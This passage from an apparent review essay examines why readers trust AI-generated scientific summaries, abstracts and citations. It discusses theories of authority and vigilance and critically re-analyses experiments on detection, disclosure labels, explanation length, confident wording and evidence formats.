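### Marks of authority

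People learn most of what they know from others and can test only a little of it. Patrick Wilson, a philosopher and librarian, started from this point in *Second-Hand Knowledge* (1983) and asked how people choose whom to believe. He used the term *cognitive authority* for an influence on someone's thinking that the person accepts as proper. According to Wilson, a text can gain this authority from its author's reputation, its publisher, the kind of document it is or the plausibility of its contents. People trust a dictionary, for example, without knowing who compiled it.

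Soo Young Rieh applied Wilson's idea to the web in *Judgment of information quality and cognitive authority in the Web* (2002). She watched 15 scholars search, recorded what they said as they worked, and interviewed them afterwards. Before opening a page, the scholars made a predictive judgement about whether it would be worth reading, and after seeing it they made an evaluative judgement. The study is small and the websites it used no longer exist, but the distinction fits references well, because a reader who never opens a cited paper makes only the predictive judgement.

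A formatted reference gives readers almost everything they need to judge a source reliable. The surnames suggest an accountable author, the journal title suggests editors and reviewers, and the volume and page numbers suggest a document that can be found. A human writer normally had to find the paper to supply these details, and risked embarrassment if it did not say what he claimed. A language model generates the same details by predicting likely text, without that work or risk.

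Readers may also treat the fact that a machine wrote a text as a sign of authority. S. Shyam Sundar's *machine heuristic* (2008) is the rule of thumb that machines are more objective, accurate or secure than people. In an experiment that he and Jinyoung Kim published in 2019, 160 people booked a flight through a human or a machine agent. They were more willing to give their credit card details to the machine, and the difference came from people who already believed in the rule. However, someone who thinks computers are good at guarding a card number may still think they are bad at reporting scientific findings.

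*Beyond "Made with AI"* cites contrary evidence from an experiment by Altay and Gilardi, in which labelling news headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy, even when they were true or written by people. The cue of a machine author can thus raise or lower belief, and the theory does not predict which. This is a general weakness of explanations based on cues, because a list of cues can fit almost any result if it does not specify how much each cue matters.

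*A new dimension of simplified science communication* describes a "scientificness effect", which Thomm and Bromme found in 2011, in which texts seemed more credible when they had references, details of method and other scientific features. Other studies found that easier texts seemed more credible. These results conflict only if scholarly features make a text harder to read. A generated summary can combine plain sentences with a full set of references, so it may benefit from both effects, although neither line of research tested that combination directly.

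These theories predict that generated references will increase belief among readers who never open them, and that a reference to an irrelevant paper will work nearly as well as a good one until readers check it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that even randomly chosen links raised trust compared with answers without links, though less than relevant links did.

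### Trust and vigilance

Ding and colleagues treat trust as not monitoring, an idea they take from the philosopher Annette Baier. Someone who trusts a mechanic, for example, doesn't stand over him while he works. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier described trust as letting other people look after something one cares about, accepting that they could do harm but expecting that they won't. References give readers a way to monitor an answer, which may make the answer seem more trustworthy even to readers who never check them.

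Ding and colleagues recorded whether people moved the mouse over a citation to see its address. People did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, and they gave those answers lower trust ratings. That fits the theory, but it does not establish whether people looked at the links because they already doubted the answer or began to doubt it after seeing a strange link. Hovering over a citation number is also a very light check.

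The larger objection is that people leave things unchecked for reasons unrelated to trust. The student in the opening section neither monitors nor trusts the system when she pastes in references she barely believes. Baier's account is also hard to apply to machines. Baier distinguished trusting someone from merely relying on their habits, since only trust can be betrayed. It is doubtful that a language model can betray anyone, so a reader may simply rely on it as she relies on a calculator.

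Dan Sperber and colleagues describe the reader as less passive in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), their term for the mental abilities that protect people from misinformation. They compare it to walking along a busy pavement, where people trust strangers not to collide with them but stay slightly alert in case one does. In their account, listeners consider both whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning and whether the claim fits what they already believe. Their evidence includes experiments in which young children preferred to learn from people who had been right before.

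Readers can judge a text by its source or by its content, and generated text makes both harder. A model that invents a reference has no motive for a suspicious reader to detect, and its competence varies from one sentence to the next. Its errors also tend to fit the reader's expectations because it produces probable text, as with the partly invented author lists that Topaz and colleagues found.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a history of helpful advice made AI advisers more persuasive, but not human ones. True advice had the clearest advantage over false advice when the adviser was human. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the human ones, with a median of 237 characters against 56, so differences in style may have contributed. Still, the pattern suggests that a researcher who checks three references and finds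 them sound may accept the fourth because of that record, even though the first three were to better-known papers.

In *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), Kourken Michaelian challenged Sperber's view that people filter out unreliable information. He argued that people are poor at detecting deception, and that communication works mainly because most speakers are honest. If he is right, readers' beliefs were accurate because human authors had reasons to be truthful, and replacing those authors with a less reliable source would harm readers even if they stayed just as alert. Sperber's account gives more reason to hope that readers will adjust after they catch a model in an error. In a survey by Ryser and colleagues, 31% of respondents described a significant loss of trust because of fabricated content, but 49% said their trust had not changed.

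### The cost of checking

A reader may also accept an unchecked reference because checking isn't worth the time. Let *p* be the chance of an error as the reader perceives it, *L* the loss if an error slips through, and *c* the cost of the check. If the check catches every error, it pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a student would spend an hour fixing a bad reference and apologizing for it, so *L* is 60 minutes. All the numbers here are invented.

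| Check | *p* | *p* × *L* | *c* | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | 2% | 1.2 minutes | 1 minute | Yes |
| Does it support the claim? | 10% | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | No |
| Does the work exist, if fluent prose halves *p*? | 1% | 0.6 minutes | 1 minute | No |

The student searches for the title but does not read the paper, even though she thinks an unsupported claim is five times as likely as a cited work that doesn't exist. Reading the paper to check the claim would be worthwhile only if *p*, the probability that the claim is unsupported, were above 10/60, or about 17%. Good prose then leads her to skip even the title search. She is not careless in the ordinary sense, because she has weighed the effort of checking against its benefit, but the fluency of the text has made her misjudge the benefit.

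Small changes in these estimates can change which checks are worth doing. If a search catches only four errors in five, the benefit of looking for the work falls from 1.2 minutes to 0.96, and the search takes more time than it saves. But Onweller and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 failed about half the time, and a student who used that rate as her *p* would put the benefit of the second check at 30 minutes. She would then read the page even if it took twice as long as she had planned.

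Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Across five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. How often they accepted bad advice depended on how hard the task was, how hard the AI's explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake, so overreliance was not a fixed habit. But participants could check the AI's answer using the maze alone, whereas readers checking a reference have to find another document and may have to pay for it.

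Stakes seem to matter outside the laboratory too. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 11% of respondents described deliberately adjusting their trust to the situation, such as whether the answer was for work or an important decision. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because courts have made failing to check worse for them than checking. The sanctions and certification orders it cites show that *L* has risen for lawyers, but they don't measure how many lawyers open every cited case.

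A researcher who cites a source without checking it may suffer nothing if the source is bad, while readers waste days on it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, but every later reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If 100 readers each spend ten minutes checking a reference that the author could have confirmed in ten, they spend nearly 17 hours in total. More likely, each reader will assume that another has already checked it.

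Somebody else could check the answer before it reaches the reader. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models a market in which services take answers from a language model and spend effort verifying them for customers. Some customers lose 1.5 units from a false answer and others lose 10. In its numerical example, a cheap language model with a 20% error rate and more checking is the better choice until the high-loss customers exceed about a quarter of the market. Above that share, a more expensive one with a 13% error rate is better. These figures are also invented, but they show why a general-purpose product may suit casual users and still leave too much work for researchers.

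Readers who check a text's claims usually check only some of them. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models how much confidence a text deserves after it passes such a check. In an example where half of all summaries are sound and the others contain one bad claim each, a reader checks five claims at random and finds nothing wrong. For a summary of ten claims, the chance that it is sound rises from 50% to 67%. For a summary of 50 claims, it rises only to 53%, because a single bad claim would probably be among the 45 left unchecked. If each faulty 50-claim summary had ten bad claims, a clean sample would raise the chance to 76%. Spot checks therefore work worst on long reports with rare errors, which are also the ones that look most dependable.

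The inequality is a poor description of how real readers reason, because they don't multiply percentages by minutes when deciding whether to check a reference. An observer can also explain any behaviour afterwards by choosing convenient values for *p* and *L*. The theory makes a prediction that could prove wrong only when researchers change one of the quantities and hold the others constant. For example, a one-click link to the publisher's record should lead readers to check much more often that a paper exists, but hardly more often that it supports the claim, because they still have to read it. Fluency theory gives no reason to expect that difference.

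### Illusions of understanding

Each of these theories concerns a decision about one text. Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, asked what happens to a whole field when its members make many such decisions. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they reviewed scientists' proposals for using AI and sorted them by the role the AI would play. They call the role of searching and summarising the literature the "Oracle".

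*Illusions of understanding* arise when people mistake information held by a tool or another person for their own knowledge. Messeri and Crockett describe an illusion of explanatory depth, in which scientists think they understand a subject better than they do. Scientists may also believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit AI tools, or believe that a tool is neutral when it reflects the standpoints of its makers and its training data. Messeri and Crockett fear scientific "monocultures", where a few methods and viewpoints crowd out the rest and scientists produce more but understand less.

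The psychological evidence on explanatory depth is fairly strong. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The ratings fell after people tried to write out how the devices worked. Messeri and Crockett argue that this extends to scientists and AI-generated summaries, but they did not measure anyone's understanding before and after using AI.

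One reply is that scientists have always relied on understanding they do not have themselves. A biologist uses a statistical test without being able to prove it valid, and she can use a review article to cite a field she has barely read. If this reliance is harmless, generated summaries are worse only if they have some further fault. One possible fault is the monoculture Messeri and Crockett describe. Ten researchers who use the same model may all miss the same paper, which is less likely with ten reviewers who have different training. However, a tool that searches widely could also broaden a researcher's reading by showing her work from neighbouring fields that she would never have found.

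Evidence on the breadth of science partly supports the worry. In a 2026 *Nature* study of tens of millions of papers, Qianyue Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but that AI research covered a nearly 5% narrower range of topics. The study included many kinds of AI, such as image recognition, so AI summaries may have had little to do with the narrowing.

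Rozenblit and Keil's procedure would test the claim about individual understanding more directly. Researchers could read either a generated summary or the paper and rate how well they understood the study. They would then explain its method and main limitation from memory and rate their understanding again. If Messeri and Crockett are right, the ratings should fall further among those who read the summary.

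## Experiments on the text: what readers can tell and what they prefer

To test whether readers trust fluent writing regardless of its accuracy, researchers have shown people several versions of the same abstract and compared their ratings. Experts usually could not tell which versions a model had written, and when they weren't told, they did not trust the polished generated versions more than the plainer human ones. Lay readers, however, put more trust in answers that were longer or sounded more confident, even though those answers were no more likely to be correct.

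### Guessing who wrote an abstract

Akpinar and colleagues took 150 machine-learning papers from October 2019 to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so people very probably wrote the abstracts without AI help. A language model then produced an edited version of each abstract by rewriting the original, and a generated version by writing a new one from the rest of the paper.

About four in five of the 69 readers held a doctorate or were working towards one. Each reader judged three abstracts from different papers, one of each type, and after each one saw all three versions for that paper and picked a favourite. Half the readers learned who or what had written each abstract. The others had to guess, and made 98 usable guesses:

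| True author | Guessed "model" | Guessed "human" | Guessed "human, edited by model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| Human | 3 | 14 | 15 |
| Human, edited by model | 4 | 11 | 18 |

The correct guesses, on the diagonal, add up to 3 + 14 + 18 = 35 of 98, or 36%, while random guessing would give 33%. Readers rarely thought a model had written a whole abstract, and they missed 30 of the 33 cases in which it had.

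The same counts also cover an easier task, which is noticing that a model was involved at all. Readers suspected this in 18 of the 32 purely human abstracts (56%) and 13 of the 33 fully generated ones (39%). With so few guesses, the difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that readers suspected the right texts.

In the study by Akpinar and colleagues, readers rated how likely it was that a model had been involved in each type of abstract, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average ratings ranged from 1.30 to 1.79, between "slightly likely" and "somewhat likely" and below the midpoint of 2. These averages seem to contradict the paper's report of a "baseline suspicion", in which ratings were above the midpoint for every type of abstract.

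The readers' explanations show how they went wrong. One credited a generated abstract to "a well educated researcher" because it was clear and down to earth. Another blamed a model for "unnecessarily complicated phrases" that a person had written. A third thought a human-written abstract sounded like the work of a non-native English speaker, but then attributed it to a model because of its structure. This last kind of mistake could harm researchers who write in a second language, since they may be accused of using AI on equally weak evidence.

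The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. These readers failed to recognise its generated abstracts as AI-written, even though those abstracts scored worst of the three types on an automatic measure of grammar and coherence. The human abstracts scored best.

Peer reviewers did not do much better with Google's Gemini. For *The Great AI Witch Hunt*, Hadan, Wang and colleagues (2024) recruited 17 people who review for leading conferences on human-computer interaction. Each read three versions of two abstracts: the original, Gemini's paraphrase of it, and a version Gemini generated from the paraphrase and parts of the paper. They rated the versions on a scale from 0 (completely human) to 10 (completely AI). The originals averaged 4.44 and the generated versions 5.12, which is not a significant difference. The paraphrases seemed the most human, with an average of 2.74.

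The reviewers disagreed about the signs of AI writing. They cited long, convoluted sentences as a sign of AI in 13% of their comments and of a human author in 3%. They cited concise language as a sign of a human author in 14% and of AI in 4%. All 17 had previously encountered or suspected undisclosed AI use in papers they reviewed, but this experience had not made them good at detecting it.

Abstracts by some newer models may be harder still to spot. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash write abstracts for 15 published urology studies. Eight urologists, seven of them still in training, read these 45 abstracts and the 15 originals without knowing which was which. They recognised 49.3% of the generated abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones. They recognised only 40.0% of Claude's, so they judged its abstracts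 to be human about as often as they did the human ones.

The urologists' confidence did not predict their accuracy. When they chose the second-highest level of confidence, they were right 49.8% of the time. They also agreed with one another no more than chance would produce, so a second opinion would have added little. Their 62.4% accuracy on human abstracts may overstate their ability, because those abstracts ranged from 135 to 572 words, far more widely than the models' did, and an unusually short or long text could have revealed that a human wrote it.

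Human readers did best in an early experiment by Gao, cited by Hack and colleagues, in which reviewers caught 68% of ChatGPT's medical abstracts, partly because they seemed vague. But ChatGPT had only titles and journal styles, and an abstract written without any results is almost inevitably vague. In an essay contest run by the journal *Stroke*, experienced reviewers scored exactly 50%.

Readers therefore can't choose which summaries to check by whether the text sounds human or machine-written. Even the more sensible cues go out of date. One reader in Akpinar and colleagues' study correctly took numbers as a sign of a human author, but in the urology test GPT-5.5's abstracts contained about twice as many numbers as the human ones.

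### Which version readers chose

Akpinar and colleagues' best-known finding is that readers prefer human abstracts edited by a model. Readers chose the edited version 45% of the time, against 27% to 28% for each of the others. The preference came from the readers who could see the labels. They chose the edited version 55% of the time. Among those who had to guess, the differences were not significant.

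The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how often readers who guessed, without labels, chose the edited version. Readers made 205 choices, 107 with labels and 98 without. They chose the edited version in 45% of all choices (about 92) and in 55% of those with labels (about 59). That leaves about 33 of the 98 choices without labels, or 34%, which is what chance would give.

So the editing itself apparently did not make readers prefer the edited abstracts. Either they liked the idea of a text that a person had written and a model had tidied, or perhaps the label prompted them to look for the merits of both. In their comments they praised the edited abstracts for clarity and flow, but readers who know that a model has polished a text will naturally mention those qualities.

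When choosing among the three versions, readers picked the one they had first studied and rated only 22% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that close scrutiny had made readers more critical of it. If so, people may think well of a summary partly because they have only skimmed it. But the other two versions also had the advantage of novelty, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of scrutiny.

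### Whether disclosure raises trust

Akpinar and colleagues also conclude that telling readers about a model's involvement raises their trust, even in fully generated abstracts. Trust scores could run from −2 to +2:

| Abstract | Reader has to guess | Reader sees the label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully generated | 0.514 | 0.544 | 0.030 |
| Human-written | 0.379 | 0.776 | 0.397 |
| Human, edited by model | 0.283 | 0.831 | 0.548 |

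For generated abstracts, the two groups' trust scores were nearly the same, at 0.544 and 0.514. The claim rests on the first being significantly above zero while the second was not. That test compares each group's average trust with neutral, so it does not show that the groups differed, and two scores this close can easily fall on either side of the significance threshold.

The other two increases are much larger, although Akpinar and colleagues report no direct test of them either. One was for abstracts labeled as written by a person alone, so disclosing AI use cannot explain it. Only the increase for the edited abstracts fits the claim reasonably well.

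The comparison is also flawed because, before rating their trust, only the people without labels had to estimate how likely it was that a model had been involved, name the author, state their confidence and give reasons. Ordinary readers don't do this, and it may have lowered trust by making people suspicious. If so, the people with labels reported more trust merely because they skipped the exercise.

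Akpinar and colleagues favour a version of this explanation, arguing that uncertain readers behave like detectives and that a label frees them to assess the content. The comments are consistent with this, since people with labels wrote more about missing figures and people without them wrote more about signs of AI. But the second group had just received instructions to look for such signs. A third group, given no label and not asked to guess whether AI wrote the text, would have shown how people respond when they simply read.

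Others citing the work have already begun to drop these qualifications. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports that fully generated abstracts scored lowest for quality and trust, and that disclosure increases trustworthiness. But readers without labels gave generated abstracts the highest trust score of the three, and even readers with labels found them slightly, though not significantly, clearer than the human-written ones.

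### Why other experiments find a penalty

Most experiments on disclosure, however, find that admitting AI use lowers trust. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied trust in supervisors, subordinates, professors and others who admitted using AI for work such as communication, analysis and art. Across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, the admission consistently lowered trust, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

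Schilke and Reimann's evidence is far stronger than two groups of about 35 readers can supply, but they measured trust in a person. Akpinar and colleagues measured trust in an abstract and the research behind it, and their readers knew nothing about the authors. Someone may think less of a professor for using ChatGPT and still believe what the professor's abstract says. An experiment by Irene Rae, which Akpinar and colleagues cite, found that a label for AI use did not change trust in the text's quality but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working.

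The distinction does not fully resolve the conflict. Akpinar and colleagues also cite work in which people rated identical texts much higher when they were labeled "Human" than when they were labeled "AI". In another experiment by Francesco Walker and colleagues, students preferred ChatGPT's correct answers to those of experts until they learned the source of each answer.

The label's wording probably matters too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a paper on AI in news writing, cites a study that found that the label "AI-generated" lowers belief in headlines. According to the paper, the researchers thought readers took the label to mean that no human had supervised the text. Akpinar and colleagues' label for edited abstracts indicated that a human had supervised the text, and those abstracts gained most from disclosure.

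Their readers were also unusual. All 69 had used language models, and Akpinar and colleagues classed 39% of them as "Disclosure Advocates", who like the technology but want authors to declare it. These readers may take a label as a sign that an author follows the rules. This can only be part of the answer, however. Another 35% were "Optimists", who on average disagreed that authors should always disclose. Schilke and Reimann also found that the penalty was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear or become a bonus.

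The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that the studies compared disclosure with different alternatives. Schilke and Reimann found that people lost more trust when a third party exposed their AI use than when they admitted it. Readers may trust an author most when the question of AI never comes up, less when the author admits to using it, and least when they suspect the author is hiding it. If so, disclosure would look harmful compared with silence that raises no questions, and helpful compared with suspicion, which is roughly what Akpinar and colleagues' guessing task created. Neither team compared all three conditions, so this explanation is a conjecture.

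It would also mean that the effect of disclosure changes over time. If readers come to suspect AI in everything, not disclosing it will no longer protect writers from distrust. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* says it is not known whether the penalty for disclosure will fade as AI becomes more common.

Hadan and colleagues found that AI-assisted writing did not hurt an abstract when reviewers didn't know whether Gemini had worked on it. They recommend disclosure and present this result as reassurance for authors who fear a penalty, but they did not test how reviewers would judge abstracts labeled as AI-assisted.

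Whichever effect is stronger, a label alone does little to help readers match their trust to a summary's accuracy, because correct and incorrect generated summaries carry the same label.

### Longer answers and confident wording

An experiment on whether style misleads people needs texts that are known to be right or wrong. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues used exam and trivia questions with known answers. They recruited 301 American adults, mostly without specialist knowledge. Each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

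The explanations helped very little. When a right answer and a wrong one are picked at random, guessing would give the right one the higher estimate 50% of the time. Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one higher 59% to 60% of the time. The models' own internal probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about reliability that the explanations did not convey.

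In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations while keeping the answers the same. The explanations opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came in three lengths. For one of the models, a long explanation typically had 115 words and a short one 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words.

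Participants trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. Longer explanations raised their trust in both right and wrong answers, but did not help them tell the two apart. They scored 54% on this with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Confident wording also had a strong effect. One confident explanation correctly said that two carts that collide and stick together share the same velocity, but it gave the false reason that collisions conserve velocity, when they actually conserve momentum. A reader who knows no physics sees a correct answer with a technical reason, stated without hesitation.

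Unlike length, expressions of confidence can be informative. Steyvers and colleagues selected cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, with "I am not sure" attached to low-probability answers and "I am sure" to high-probability ones. In those cases, participants estimated more accurately how likely the answers were to be correct and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not supply a better one. Confidence wording helps only if it matches the model's actual reliability. Mobini and colleagues found that remarks about doubt or checking in GPT-5.5's reasoning summaries were not a guide to its reliability.

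Participants who could give their own answer agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model would have been right in 39%. More suspicion would therefore have made their answers slightly less accurate.

The experiment probably overstates how overconfident people are in AI answers in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the full range of the models' confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants who were used to such systems answering easier questions correctly would overestimate their accuracy on these. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are also old. But neither point explains why a longer explanation made the same answer more believable.

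A specialist might well resist being swayed by a longer explanation, since it gives her more statements to check against what she knows. Most participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study lacked that knowledge.

### Simpler summaries

Markowitz (2024), in *From complexity to clarity*, tested whether simple writing makes people think better of scientists. The journal *PNAS* prints a short "significance statement" for non-specialists beside each abstract. Markowitz gave GPT-4 the abstracts of 800 *PNAS* papers and the journal's instructions for these statements. GPT-4's statements were simpler than the scientists' own; they used more common words and were more readable.

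He then showed 274 American adults statements from the five papers with the largest difference in common words. Each participant read three statements, some by GPT-4 and some by the scientists, without being told which were which, and rated each statement's author on a seven-point scale. GPT-4's statements received higher author ratings for credibility (4.72, against 4.47 for the scientists' statements) and trustworthiness (4.70 against 4.42), but lower ratings for intelligence (5.00 against 5.15).

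Markowitz repeated the test with 250 new people and 20 papers. The gains shrank to 0.08 for credibility and 0.07 for trustworthiness, and neither was statistically significant. Only the loss in perceived intelligence replicated. The original gains may have depended on the five papers used in the first test, or on how extreme the contrast in wording was. Either way, gains that shrink when more papers are tested are weak evidence that simple summaries win trust.

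The larger experiment also asked people to explain the research in their own words, and those who had read GPT-4's version gave more accurate accounts. This complicates the worry about fluency, because text that is easier to read can bring real understanding, not just the feeling of it. However, the improvement on a multiple-choice question was not significant. GPT-4 and GPT-4o graded the written accounts, and because they are closely related to the system that wrote the simple statements, they might give higher scores to accounts that echo its phrasing.

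Markowitz did not have experts check GPT-4's statements against the papers, though he suggests doing so in later work. A participant could therefore accurately describe a statement that overgeneralised the study. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of style, because GPT-4 determined both the content and the wording.

In both experiments, people thought the simple statements were more likely to be written by a human and the complex ones by AI. This is consistent with Akpinar and colleagues' reader crediting a "well educated researcher" and with Gemini's paraphrases looking human. Many readers apparently still expect AI to write stiffly. They therefore don't apply any doubts they have about AI to clear generated prose, and they may apply them to awkward human writing.

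### How much of the fluency prediction survives

Experiments with researchers and doctors give little support to the simple form of the prediction, that better prose earns more trust. When the abstracts had no labels, Akpinar and colleagues' readers gave the edited ones the lowest trust score of the three types. Hadan and colleagues' reviewers rated the originals, paraphrases and generated versions much the same for accuracy and reliability. The urologists' credibility ratings were between 3.28 and 3.42 out of five for all four kinds of author.

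Hadan and colleagues' design should have favoured the fluency theory, because each reviewer saw three versions of the same abstract, and fluency is supposed to matter most when people can compare easy text with difficult text. Reviewers did rate the paraphrases as more honest than the originals in a more elaborate analysis, which is one hint in the theory's favour. But honesty was one of several ratings from 17 people, and the simpler test showed no difference.

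These null results are only weak evidence that polish has no effect. The samples are small, and the urologists agreed so little about credibility that their ratings may have been mostly noise. The human-written abstracts were also good. Hadan and colleagues took the most-cited example paper in each topic of a leading conference, and the urology abstracts came from journals such as *European Urology* and *The Lancet Oncology*. A model has little room to improve on those, but it could make far more difference to a clumsy draft or to a technical paper that it rewrites for a student.

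Among lay readers, simplicity had a small effect on trust that did not hold up with more texts. Length and confident wording had clearer effects, but ease of reading (processing fluency) doesn't explain them well, since a 115-word explanation takes more effort to read than a nine-word one. People may treat detail as a sign that somebody has done the work, as they do with references. Lay readers do respond to features of a text that carry no information about whether it is right, which supports the practical worry. The fluency theory has less support, because ease of reading may not be the most important of these features.

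None of the experiments on abstracts compared accurate summaries with deliberately faulty ones, so none could show that polish hides errors. Some could not have measured accuracy at all. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Scientific Writing*, the AI-generated abstracts were based on article titles alone, so raters who scored their "accuracy" could judge only whether they sounded plausible. Akpinar and colleagues' readers also rated trust without seeing the papers.

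## Experiments on references and supporting evidence

People trust an AI-written answer slightly more when it has citations, and part of that increase may come from irrelevant citations. The kind of evidence shown beside an answer seems to matter more. In one experiment, people who saw passages from the source caught about four in five errors, while people who saw a model's explanation caught fewer than half. When people vote on which of two answers is better, the general public tends to favour answers with irrelevant citations, while researchers tend to vote against them.

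### Adding citations to an answer

Ding and colleagues recruited 303 people online in March 2024 and had each of them ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The researchers' website cut every answer to three sentences and showed it with zero, one or five citations. Each participant saw the same number of citations on all ten answers and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

ChatGPT wrote the answers without using the cited pages. The website then sent each finished answer to Google and attached the top results as "valid" citations, so these pages were on the right subject. In the random condition, it attached pages found for other people's questions. Each citation appeared only as a number in brackets, and readers had to hover over it to see the web address.

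Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Having any citation raised trust by about 0.4 points, but the difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. The extra four may have added so little because someone who always sees one citation per answer has no reason to think of it as few.

Ding and colleagues also report that the gain held when the citations were random. This claim is less secure. Their statistical model, which adjusts for age, education and similar factors, adds 0.394 points for having citations and subtracts 0.268 if they are random. Random citations would then be worth

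0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126 points

more than none. The group averages suggest a somewhat larger gain. Answers with citations averaged 8.14 overall, and 87 of the 197 people who saw citations had random ones. If those people's ratings were 0.268 lower than the others', they averaged about 7.99, which is 0.26 above the answers without citations. The adjustments might explain the discrepancy, or the way the model treated people who saw no citations.

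Both estimates of the gain are small, and the researchers did not test it directly. Their only direct comparison with uncited answers was limited to answers whose random citations readers had checked. These averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers with no citations, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.38). Since readers chose which citations to check, we can't infer much from this result about answers whose random citations went unchecked.

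The lower ratings for answers with random citations are also puzzling, because nobody could tell a random citation from a valid one without checking it, and readers checked only about one answer in ten. To account for the whole difference, the checked answers would have to be rated about 2.7 points lower, and their ratings were not nearly that low. The researchers also found no drop in the ratings readers gave after a check, as there might have been if finding one absurd link made them distrust every later answer.

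The two groups of readers may have differed by chance. The analysis treats each rating as independent, although every participant gave ten, and this makes the results look more certain than they are. If any two ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the real margin of error would be nearly twice the reported one. The gain from having citations would still be statistically significant, but the drop for random ones would not.

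### Why checking goes with lower trust

In the same experiment, 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. A quarter of those who saw one citation per answer did so, compared with 58% of those who saw five. Some of these checks may have been accidental, since a mouse is more likely to pass over five citation numbers in a row than over one.

Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers they checked, but they rated each answer only once, so it is unclear whether they doubted an answer before or after checking it. Something else could also have caused both the check and the low rating. Participants wrote their own questions, and someone asking about a medical symptom may be warier of the answer, and keener to see its source, than someone asking for the height of a mountain. Men, city residents and political liberals also checked more often than others. The researchers adjusted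 for such traits, but they could not adjust for how much each question mattered to the person asking it.

To find out whether checking citations lowers trust, researchers would have to randomly assign which ones each reader opens, and preferably ask for a trust rating before and after. Trust should rise if the source is good and fall if it is irrelevant.

### Showing readers the evidence

Ding and colleagues did not record whether ChatGPT's answers were right, so their experiment can't show whether citations help people catch mistakes. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) planted errors to test how well people catch them when given different kinds of evidence. They used three articles about threatened animals from *The Conversation*, a website that publishes research news for general readers. A language model extracted five pieces of information from each article, including the study's location,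 the threat to the animal and the main finding.

All 15 extracted answers were correct, so the researchers had the model write a plausible false version of each. One article reported that feeding the predators of the capercaillie, a large grouse, cut nest predation from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. In the false version, feeding raised breeding success by 35% and cut predator sightings by 70%. Readers can't tell from the wording that this version is false, so they have to consult the article.

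The participants were 162 American adults, who judged whether each answer was correct. On average, 30% of the answers they saw were false. One group could consult the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that a standard search formula ranked closest to the answer in wording. The third saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The researchers excluded people who had repeatedly failed to open this material, so the results describe readers who did look at the evidence:

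| | Full article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The three kinds of evidence are probably not equally good, although the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (first row). People who saw explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, but only 70% of the answers were true (second row).

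### How many errors readers caught

The share of errors that each group caught follows from the first two rows. Let *d* be the share of false answers that readers rejected and *c* the share of true answers that they accepted. A judgement is correct if the reader accepts a true answer or rejects a false one, so accuracy is

*A* = 0.7*c* + 0.3*d*.

Readers accept true answers at the rate *c* and false ones at the rate 1 − *d*, so the share of answers accepted is

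*Q* = 0.7*c* + 0.3(1 − *d*).

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *c* and leaves *A* − *Q* = 0.3(2*d* − 1). Rearranged, this gives

*d* = (1 + (*A* − *Q*)/0.3) / 2.

For the people who saw explanations, *d* is (1 + (0.808 − 0.865)/0.3)/2, or about 0.40. Putting *d* back into the first equation gives *c*. The results for all three groups are:

| | Full article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
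|---|---|---|---|
| False answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| True answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Accepted answers that were false | 11% | 9% | 21% |

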